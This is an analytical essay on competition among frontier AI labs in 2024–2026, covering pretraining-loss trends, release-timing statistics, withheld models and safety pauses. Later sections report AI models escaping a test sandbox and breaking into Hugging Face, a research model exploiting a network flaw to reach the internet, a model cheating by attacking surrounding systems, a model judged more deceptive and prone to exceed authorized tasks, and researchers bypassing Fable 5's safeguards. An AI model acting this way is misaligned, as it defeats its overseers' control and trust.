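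In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures, excluding an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects more new abilities to appear at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

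OpenAI credits long-term research and investment in computing power for most of this acceleration and automation for a smaller part, even though it looks like the takeoff that the single-leader view predicts. AI has still made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's latest models. gw (2026) offers a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform*, saying that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would make progress speed up sharply even if AI had contributed nothing, and the fast period might be short.

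Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. o3's base model had almost the same loss as GPT-4o's, 0.902 against 0.904, but o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than either but scored 12 points below o3. Before 2026, OpenAI was improving its models quickly while its loss hardly moved, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss can't mean that overall progress became seven times as fast. Similarly, Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good base models, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier.

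The record contains even less evidence about the gap between labs. In December, Kaplan (2026) replied to OpenAI's loss curve by publishing Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But the two companies used different data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explained in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A lab could have the lower curve simply because its test text was easier to predict.

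Microsoft provides one direct comparison, because it has access to OpenAI's test data and splits text into tokens in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. At OpenAI's recent pace, that is about four and a half months behind the model with a loss of 0.76. Microsoft is an unusually well-informed follower, so we may not be able to infer much about Google or Anthropic from this comparison.

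### Which rate the evidence constrains

In the small model with compounding rate k and catch-up rate c, the leader's pace of progress grows at rate k. If Anthropic's pace doubled over the year to October 2026, k was about 0.06 a month. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times puts k between 0.02 and 0.09. Since METR attributes only about 80% of the speedup to AI, k is probably a little lower. But k could also rise as AI takes on more of the research, and one year of data from one company is too little to rule that out.

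The best estimate of c comes from reasoning models. OpenAI's margin over its rivals on the Epoch index fell from 7.5 points when it released o1 to 2.4 when it released o3 four months later. In the model, this means c exceeded k by about 0.3 a month. The estimate rests on a single episode, and it probably overstates how much rivals learned from OpenAI, because some of the catching up came from their own research. If c were still about 0.3 among the top labs, it would have to fall by roughly 80% before a k of 0.06 could make leads grow.

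Labs with much less computing power can fall behind more easily. Gan's model of two countries uses a catch-up rate of 10.6% a month for the follower, only slightly above the top of METR's range for k. A modest further speedup at the frontier could therefore leave those labs behind while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed close to one another.

The evidence puts rough limits on k, at least at Anthropic, but not on c in late 2026. In the reasoning episode, rivals could study a released model, and several of them were already investigating the method. Labs are now more careful about what they disclose. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers," and McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speedup would risk giving others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid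 Slowdown Calls* (2026). Such secrecy could push c well below its early 2025 level, and public data on released models would show the change only months later.

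## Do labs time releases against each other?

A rumor that Anthropic was working on a chatbot led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT months earlier than it might have. OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, according to a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express. After OpenAI heard the rumor in mid-November 2022, Altman told staff to produce a chatbot as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on November 30.

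The rumor was true. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude early that year, but it kept the chatbot private for safety research and didn't launch it until a few months after ChatGPT. So OpenAI was racing a rival that had so far chosen not to release its product. This resembles Choi and colleagues' race based on fear of missing out, in which each lab launches only because it expects the other to.

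Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters about the rush. For most launches, outsiders lack such evidence and have only the dates, which can fall close together for many reasons.

### The launch record

The table lists models that were at or near the top of each lab's range when they came out. It leaves out smaller and cheaper models, image and voice models, and updates that kept an old name.

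| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan.–March 2024 | – | Claude 3 (March 4) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Feb. 15) | – |
| April–June 2024 | GPT-4o (May 13) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 20) | – | – |
| July–Sept. 2024 | o1-preview (Sept. 12) | – | – | – |
| Oct.–Dec. 2024 | o1 (Dec. 5) | – | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec. 11) | – |
| Jan.–March 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb. 27) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb. 24) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (Feb. 5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 25) | Grok 3 (Feb. 17) |
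| April–June 2025 | o3 (April 16) | Claude Opus 4 (May 22) | – | – |
| July–Sept. 2025 | GPT-5 (Aug. 7) | Claude Opus 4.1 (Aug. 5), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sept. 29) | – | Grok 4 (July 9) |
| Oct.–Dec. 2025 | GPT-5.1 (Nov. 12), GPT-5.2 (Dec. 11) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov. 24) | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov. 18) | Grok 4.1 Fast (Nov. 19) |
| Jan.–March 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb. 5), GPT-5.4 (March 5) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb. 5) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb. 19) | – |
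| April–June 2026 | GPT-5.5 (April 23) | Claude Opus 4.7 (April 16), Claude Opus 4.8 (May 28), Claude Fable 5 (June 9) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 19) | Grok 4.3 Beta (April 17) |
| July–Sept. 2026 | GPT-5.6 (July 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sept. 3) | Claude Opus 5 (July 24), Claude Fable 5.1 (Sept. 1), Claude Opus 5.5 (Sept. 22) | Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 21), Gemini 3.7 Flash (Aug. 13), Gemini 3.8 Flash (Sept. 2) | Grok 4.5 (July 8), Grok 4.6 (Aug. 12) |
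| Oct.–Nov. 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov. 17) | Claude Fable 5.2 (Nov. 9) | Gemini 4 Argon (Oct. 13), Gemini 4 Carbon (Nov. 10) | – |

Most of the dates come from the labs' own logs: OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and *Release notes* (2026), Google's developer log (2026), and the *Release Notes* of xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. The date for Grok 4.6 comes from Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). The xAI column starts with Grok 3. It omits Grok 4.7 because Real Python's *Grok*, which lists it as the leading model in the family, gives no launch date. Gemini 4 Neon is also omitted for lack of a launch date.

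On average, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each launched a top model every 22 weeks in 2024, every 12 weeks in 2025 and every seven weeks in 2026. The 2024 interval is slightly too long because it leaves out updates such as Anthropic's improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October. The 2026 average overstates Google's pace because four of its seven launches were Flash models. Sullivan pointed out that the time between entirely new flagships has changed much less.

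Developer logs can also give misleading dates. OpenAI's log lists GPT-5.3-Codex under February 24, 2026, the day outside developers could first build on it. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* (2026) and Epoch AI both date the launch to February 5, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Using the log alone would put the two releases 19 days apart, when they were actually less than an hour apart. The table uses the earlier date where the two differ, except for Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, which are listed by general release date.

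### Launches with evidence of a response

GPT-5.2 is the best-known recent case. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025 and took first place on the Epoch index. About two weeks later, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo and told staff to put improving ChatGPT ahead of other projects. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. The press reported that OpenAI had planned to launch it later in December, while the company's executives said the model had been in development for many months.

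Both accounts could be right. OpenAI couldn't have built GPT-5.2 in the ten days after the memo, but it could have cut a week or two from the final preparations. A short interval between releases isn't good evidence of a rush. GPT-5.2 came 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come 97 days after GPT-5, but GPT-5.4 came 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex with no reported emergency.

OpenAI's launches after DeepSeek's R1 are weaker evidence of a competitive response than their dates suggest. After R1 came out on January 20, 2025, Altman promised to bring some releases forward, and OpenAI launched o3-mini on January 31. But Altman had already said on January 17 that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks, so R1 can't have moved that date by much. OpenAI launched deep research, a research agent, on February 2. It may have moved that launch forward because of R1, but the date alone doesn't show that it did.

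Labs also respond by changing what they build. The Indian Express reports that around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the following February. OpenAI later put more resources into its coding product, Codex, after a late 2025 update to Claude Code helped Anthropic pull ahead among business customers. Because these responses take months, they could explain similarities between rivals' products better than they could explain same-day launches.

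Prices can change much faster. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra. It charged $2 per million tokens of new input and $0.10 per million for input it had already stored, half its predecessor's price for stored input. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 5.5 a day earlier at $2 and $0.20. On October 7, eight days after OpenAI's release, Anthropic cut the $0.20 to $0.10. Neither company's log includes a reason, but the matching prices make it likely that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI.

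### Coincidences without evidence of intent

Many other launches have fallen suspiciously close together, though no one has published evidence that one lab moved its date because of the other.

| Date | Launches |
|---|---|
| Feb. 15, 2024 | Google announces Gemini 1.5, and OpenAI shows its video generator, Sora |
| May 13–14, 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o the day before Google's I/O conference |
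| Nov. 20–21, 2024 | OpenAI updates GPT-4o, and Google releases an experimental Gemini the next day |
| Aug. 5, 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.1, and OpenAI releases its open-weight gpt-oss models |
| Nov. 12–24, 2025 | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Feb. 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, then GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour |
| Sept. 1–3, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra on consecutive days |
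| Sept. 22, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol |

OpenAI had probably fixed the launch date of GPT-5.3-Codex well before February 5, 2026, because it also launched Frontier, a platform for managing AI agents, alongside the model, as IBM notes. Developers had to wait 19 days before they could build on GPT-5.3-Codex. That was normal for OpenAI's coding models, since the wait was 15 days for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 27 for GPT-5.2-Codex, so it doesn't suggest that OpenAI launched the model before it was ready.

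The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (September 2026) counted Meta as a fourth lab with a major release in the same week. One of the four dates had a known internal cause, since OpenAI had earlier slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On launch day, only a limited set of organizations got access, with most customers to follow "in the coming days". A lab can move an announcement with limited access by a few days more easily than it can move a full release, so OpenAI could have settled on a rough date based on safety testing and then picked the exact day in response to Fable 5.1.

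OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which beat the more expensive Fable 5.1 on nearly every test in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A week later OpenAI released a better version, GPT-6.1 Sol, so it isn't obvious why it launched the first one, unless it wanted a model to compete with Opus 5.5. Three days after launch, OpenAI had to fix a bug in how GPT-6 Sol processed images. That could be a sign of haste, but GPT-5.4 had needed a similar fix, and OpenAI may just have wanted to release Sol together with the cheaper Luna.

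### How much clustering chance would produce

Suppose a lab has three rivals, each of which launches a model at random times, on average once every six weeks. Together they average 3 × 7/42 = 0.5 launches a week, so the chance of at least one in any given week is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. Even if the labs ignored each other, then, about two in five launches would be followed by a rival's within a week.

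Shared dates are rarer. If two labs each launch every six weeks (8.7 times a year) on random days, they will share a date 8.7 × 8.7/365 = 0.21 times a year, or about once in five years. But labs prefer midweek, and 21 of the 24 launches in the table for 2026 fell on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. If both labs use only those three days, they will share a date about once in two years.

In 2026, the timing of launches was close to random at the scale of a week. Of those 24 launches, ten had a launch by another lab in the table on the same day or in the next six days. Random timing at the labs' actual pace would produce about seven, and the difference is too small to mean much.

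The record looks less random at the scale of a day. Seven pairs of launches by different labs fell on the same day or on consecutive days. Allowing for labs' preference for midweek launches, random timing would produce about three such pairs, and seven or more only about one time in 40. All three of xAI's launches fell within a day of a rival's. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample is small and it is easy to notice a striking pattern first and then calculate how unlikely it was.

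Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the benchmarking company Arena, told Reuters that a release from either Anthropic or OpenAI leads people to expect one from the other soon. In 2026, this pattern held in only one direction. OpenAI launched a top model within eight days after four of Anthropic's eight launches, compared with about one expected if the timing were random. After an OpenAI launch, Anthropic always took at least 15 days to release its next top model. These dates are consistent with OpenAI keeping finished models ready to answer Anthropic, but also with Anthropic correctly guessing when OpenAI was about to launch and going first.

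Chance can explain most of the launches that fell within a week of each other, such as GPT-5.5 seven days after Claude Opus 4.7, or Claude Opus 5 three days after Gemini 3.6 Flash. It could also explain one of the two days in 2026 when OpenAI and Anthropic both had launches, and perhaps both days.

The November 2025 launches are borderline evidence that labs cluster their releases, though Qi cites them as confirmation. At the 2025 pace of releases, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all launch within 12 days of each other about once in four years. At the 2026 pace, they would do so about once a year.

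Some coincidences are harder to attribute to chance. Three labs that each launched every seven weeks would all launch in the same calendar week by chance only about once in seven or eight years. In September 2026 three labs did, and Meta launched that week too. On February 5, 2026, two labs launched within an hour of each other. If two labs shared a launch date once in two years and launched at random times in an eight-hour working day, they would come that close about once in nine years, or more often if both favored the same hour.

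The evidence for deliberate timing is still weaker than these odds suggest, because observers would have been just as struck if Google and Meta had shared a release date, or if the match had come in any other month. Four labs form six pairs, any of which could share a date.

The odds are least useful for May 2024. Google announces the date of I/O months ahead, so OpenAI knew when it chose May 13 that Google would present new models the next day. OpenAI may still have had other reasons for choosing that date. Labs rarely publish the dates of ordinary releases in advance, so they probably knew of a rival's date in fewer cases than it seems.

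### Other reasons launches bunch

Labs schedule some releases for their own conferences, regardless of what rivals do. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash at I/O on May 19, 2026, and OpenAI made GPT-5 Pro available to developers at DevDay on October 6, 2025. But a model may not be ready in time for a conference. WaveSpeed's *Gemini 3.5 Pro and Flash* (2026) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the I/O audience that Gemini 3.5 Pro would ship the next month. Google's log lists no Gemini 3.5 Pro release by mid-October, when Gemini 4 Argon came out instead.

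Conferences can cause releases to cluster directly, and also by giving rival labs a fixed date to time their launches around. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 two days after Google I/O opened and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before OpenAI's DevDay.

Shared technical advances lead labs to launch models within months of each other. Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out within ten days of each other in February 2025, and the first two were among the reasoning models that followed o1. Launches could also cluster if several labs received a new generation of chips and started training at the same time. This should affect Google less, because it designs its own chips. Neither cause would often put two launches on the same day, since training and testing times vary by weeks.

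Planned stock listings give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to look strong at the same time. On June 1, 2026, four days after releasing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic announced that it had filed confidentially to go public. OpenAI announced its filing on June 8, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 the next day. Two labs that each wanted a strong model on sale before meeting investors would launch in the same months even if they ignored each other's release dates.

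Both companies clearly care about each other's listing dates. According to The Indian Express, each sees an advantage in listing first, because the first listing could influence how investors value the second company. Executives at each pressed their advisers for information about the other's plans, and some banks separated their teams to prevent leaks. Altman clashed with OpenAI's finance chief over whether OpenAI could be ready so soon, though he said publicly that he didn't want to rush. This is good evidence that executives at these companies time major events against each other, which makes deliberate timing of model launches more believable. But a company lists only once, while launches come every seven weeks, so launching second matters much less than listing second.

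### Which models the record fits

Labs did not avoid each other's launches in 2026, and if anything their launches fell closer together than would be expected by chance. This contradicts the simplest model of release timing, which predicts that labs will space out their launches because those in the same week split the attention. Labs must lose less by sharing attention than by leaving a rival alone in the headlines while customers decide what to use.

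The standard two-lab preemption model predicts one early release and then a long gap. This fits the release of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched early because it feared coming second, months before Anthropic launched Claude. It doesn't fit the launches of 2025 and 2026 well, because the second lab usually followed within weeks and sometimes within hours. Those launches are closer to the other case in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, where moving first gains a firm so little that both can adopt at the same time.

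Release dates show little evidence of the waiting game that Choi and colleagues describe, in which labs hold back to see whether a rival's model is safe. The labs launched more often each year even as their models became more dangerous. Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022 for safety reasons, but it was doing its own research rather than waiting to learn from another lab's accident.

Under the single-leader view, the leader should choose its release dates without reacting to rivals. OpenAI was arguably in that position in 2022, when no rival had a popular product, yet a rumor led it to move its launch. The release of GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence against this view, because Gemini 3 Pro had passed OpenAI's best public model, and even a leader with a better unreleased model might respond to that.

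Anthropic's suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026 provides another test. The model was almost tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at the top of the Epoch index, so a rival with a finished model had an unusually good opportunity to launch it. None of the other three labs in the table launched one until Grok 4.5 came out on July 8 and GPT-5.6 a day later. If labs kept strong models ready and released them whenever rivals were weak, at least one should have come out in June. But random timing would leave a gap that long about 40% of the time, and rivals couldn't have known how long the suspension would last.

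The record best fits a modest version of the multi-lab view. Labs release models about as soon as they are ready, and releases are now so frequent that many coincide by chance. Rivals seem to shift the final date, usually by days or weeks. The largest shift with good evidence is still ChatGPT's, at more than three months, and it involved a new product built on technology that OpenAI already had.

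## Do public releases still show who is ahead?

On September 8, 2026, five days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, Axios reported. Any ranking of the labs by their public models that week therefore left out OpenAI's strongest model.

Hidden models are the main difficulty in testing the single-leader and multi-lab views on public data. A single leader would keep its best model for its own research, so close public rankings fit both views. Two labs that tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index might be equal, or one might have an internal model that is months ahead. Hiding progress can also change how labs behave. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab that deploys late can race without its rivals noticing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed enough about the models they were holding back to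 give some idea of the size of the problem.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, it said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software.

Anthropic's stated reason was the model's skill at hacking. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also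 wanted to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 nine weeks later, on June 9. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) described it as the first publicly available model in the Mythos class. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

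During those nine weeks, Meta released Muse Spark, xAI released Grok 4.3 Beta, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The Pro version of GPT-5.5 started 5.8 points ahead of any other lab's model on the Epoch index, the largest public lead since o1. But two weeks before GPT-5.5 came out, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a range of coding tests. OpenAI's lead disappeared the day Fable 5 came out, so part of it probably existed only among released models.

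### Government clearance for Fable 5

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It still trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. US officials were reportedly also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's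 permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

Fortune (2026) reported that on June 26 the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

Anthropic has since promised to give government evaluators earlier access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. By August, both Anthropic and OpenAI were dealing with a voluntary federal review process whose details the government hadn't published, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). After what happened to Fable 5, a lab has good reason to wait for the government's approval even if no law requires it. Outsiders could mistake that wait for a lab choosing to hold back a model.

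### OpenAI's partial halt

In July, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company disclosed this on August 18, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety.

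A second problem had come up in the meantime. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, which it was still testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets this threshold, requires the company to halt further development of a critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

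OpenAI's halt was only partial. Some Astra training continued under stricter controls, while the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the slowdown and estimates that monitoring a workload added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run models.

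OpenAI confirmed the critical rating on September 1 and released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. It hadn't announced a release date before the warning, so the true delay could be shorter or longer. A small group of testers got access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models during those 27 days. xAI launched Grok 4.6, Google launched two Flash models, DeepSeek updated V4 Pro, and Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 two days before Astra. Axios reported that Anthropic had publicly argued in mid-August that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Although OpenAI slowed down and its closest competitor did not, Astra still took first place on the Epoch index when it launched.

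### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized tasks and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). NDTV Profit reported in *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* that the model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on a hard task. But it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

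That was a sharp reversal from four weeks earlier, when OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date in *Path to Astra* (2026). One of OpenAI's tests, based on the Hugging Face break-in, gave models a very hard task and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Evidently a lab can't assume that the next version of a safe model will also be safe enough to release.

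OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a research model used a flaw in a network setting to get limited internet access on September 20, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra, depending on the planned date. In the meantime, Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after that launch, acknowledged that stricter safety requirements were slowing the company's releases.

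### How far ahead are the hidden models?

The dates of these cases give a rough minimum for the time gap between the models a lab has and the models it sells. The last column of the table converts each gap into points on the Epoch index, using the public frontier's pace of about 14 points a year.

| Model | Lab known to have it by | Public release | Gap | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
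| OpenAI o3 | December 2024 | April 16, 2025 | 4 months | 4.7 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mid-March 2026 | June 9 (Fable 5) | 12 weeks | 3.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early August 2026 | September 3 | 4 weeks | 1.1 points |
| OpenAI's unnamed mathematics model | September 8, 2026 | November 17 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 10 weeks | 2.7 points |

Two rows depend on guesses. Anthropic said only that its partners had been using Mythos Preview for "several weeks" by April 7, which the table counts as three. The last row assumes that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public model as good as the one that produced the proof. If it wasn't as good, the gap is longer. Staff may also have had any of these models for some time before outsiders heard about them.

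If every lab has a similar gap of one to four months, public releases still rank the labs correctly and only understate the level of the frontier. The ranking can be wrong when one lab holds its models back for longer than another. Suppose two labs are tied in public, but one releases its models after four weeks and the other after 12. The lab that waits longer is eight weeks ahead, or about 2.2 points, which is close to OpenAI's average public lead of 2.6 points between September 2024 and June 2026. A public lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence about which lab has the best model, while a lead of eight points would be hard to explain by differences in release delay.

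METR probably knows more than any other outsider about the gap between Anthropic's released and unreleased models, but its October assessment mainly estimates how fast the company's models were improving, not the size of that gap. If staff were right that the best internal model made them twice as productive as Mythos 5 had, Anthropic's internal models had improved a lot since June. Some of that progress may have reached customers in Fable 5.2 a few weeks later.

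Models withheld from public release can also leave traces in public data. Mantell and Stewart describe a count in which 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos. Someone watching only model launches in April and May would have missed the cause. But the spike came two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, so this kind of evidence is too slow to show who is ahead now. Other labs' models may also have found some of the flaws.

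### Rivals in the labs' safety policies

Labs' safety policies can also affect release dates, because some allow a lab to relax its standards if a rival is less careful. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company reduce its safeguards in a capability area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with high or critical capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

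OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards prevent less harm once someone else has released an unprotected model. Google DeepMind's framework leaves the company similar room to adjust. Anthropic went further in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause, citing competition.

OpenAI's clause drew immediate criticism, and Fortune (2025) quoted Max Tegmark, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, in its account of the objections. The worry is that the least careful lab could set the standard for everyone. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits that risk but doesn't eliminate it. If every careful lab had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above the careless lab's level.

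The clause may also be hard to apply, since a lab rarely knows enough about a rival's safeguards to confirm anything rigorously. OpenAI didn't cite the clause when it released Astra, and instead judged its safeguards sufficient by its own standard.

In 2026, the labs' written policies were a poor guide to what they did. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview less than two months after dropping its promise to pause. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a critical model, but when it had one, it halted only part of the work and started rewriting the policy. Someone trying to predict release dates would have learned more from safety test results than from either policy.

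### How long should defenders have a model first?

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, and *The Oracle's Gambit* (July 2026) presents a formal model for estimating how long such a head start should last. In it, a lab first chooses how many weeks to keep a new AI model from attackers. Defenders then race to patch software flaws before attackers exploit them. A defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backward from the patch once it has shipped. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model used.

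The table shows the average time each side would need for a single flaw, calculated from the paper's probabilities. It leaves out attackers who work backward from a patch.

| Defenders use | Attackers use | Weeks until the patch ships | Weeks until an exploit is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

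If both sides get the better model, attackers' head start grows from about a week and a half to three weeks, because they have fewer steps to complete. If only defenders get it, the patch usually ships first. Users need another nine weeks to install it everywhere, so defenders benefit from having the better model for much longer than it takes to write a patch.

For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start is 24 weeks when there are two flaws to fix and 12 weeks when there is one. These lengths depend on an assumed weekly cost of delay and on uncertain probabilities from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1. Some head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases when the paper's calculation was repeated with other probabilities from the experts' range, so the evidence for early access is much stronger than the evidence for 24 weeks.

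A head start ends when attackers can get an equally good model from someone else, so in practice rivals would limit how long it can last. In cybersecurity, open-weight models lag by six to seven months, slightly longer than the 24 weeks, but a closed rival with weak safeguards could end the head start much sooner.

Anthropic and OpenAI give defenders early access to the dangerous abilities and sell everyone else a version with those abilities blocked. A lab that does this can give defenders a head start of many months and still keep most of its sales, as long as the safeguards work.

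### Why labs hold models back

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview resembles a secure leader's behavior more than any other case does, but safety is the more likely explanation for the delay. The model was much better than anything Anthropic sold, and the company didn't hurry to release it after GPT-5.5 came out. However, a lab trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to have published the model's test scores or given the model to Google and Microsoft, which are both building competing models. Independent developer Simon Willison, who didn't have access, found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

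OpenAI's halts fit the single-leader view less well. In that view, a secure leader holds back a release to use the model for research, but OpenAI interrupted the research itself. It did so while Anthropic carried on, and later told other labs that the September pause had hurt its competitive position, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Competition for staff may have favored a pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff had recently left.

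*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists other motives that cynics might suggest: shutting out competitors, cutting costs before going public, or running out of computing power. Prices offer some support for the last of these. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 launched at $10 and $50. Anthropic may have found it hard to serve Mythos Preview to millions of people in April. But the high price might only reflect what a few security teams were willing to pay, rather than what the model cost to run.

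Fear of copying seems to have affected how Anthropic released Fable 5 more than when. *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Restricted Mythos 5 Model* (2026) noted that the model automatically redirects some requests that look like attempts to copy it through distillation. Filters like these give a lab less reason to keep a model private, as long as they work well.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows how a safety failure could produce the same gap as a deliberate strategy. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A model that fails to meet that bar might still be good enough for its own researchers, who can watch it more closely. If safety tests keep blocking releases while internal use continues, a lab could build a large hidden lead without planning to.

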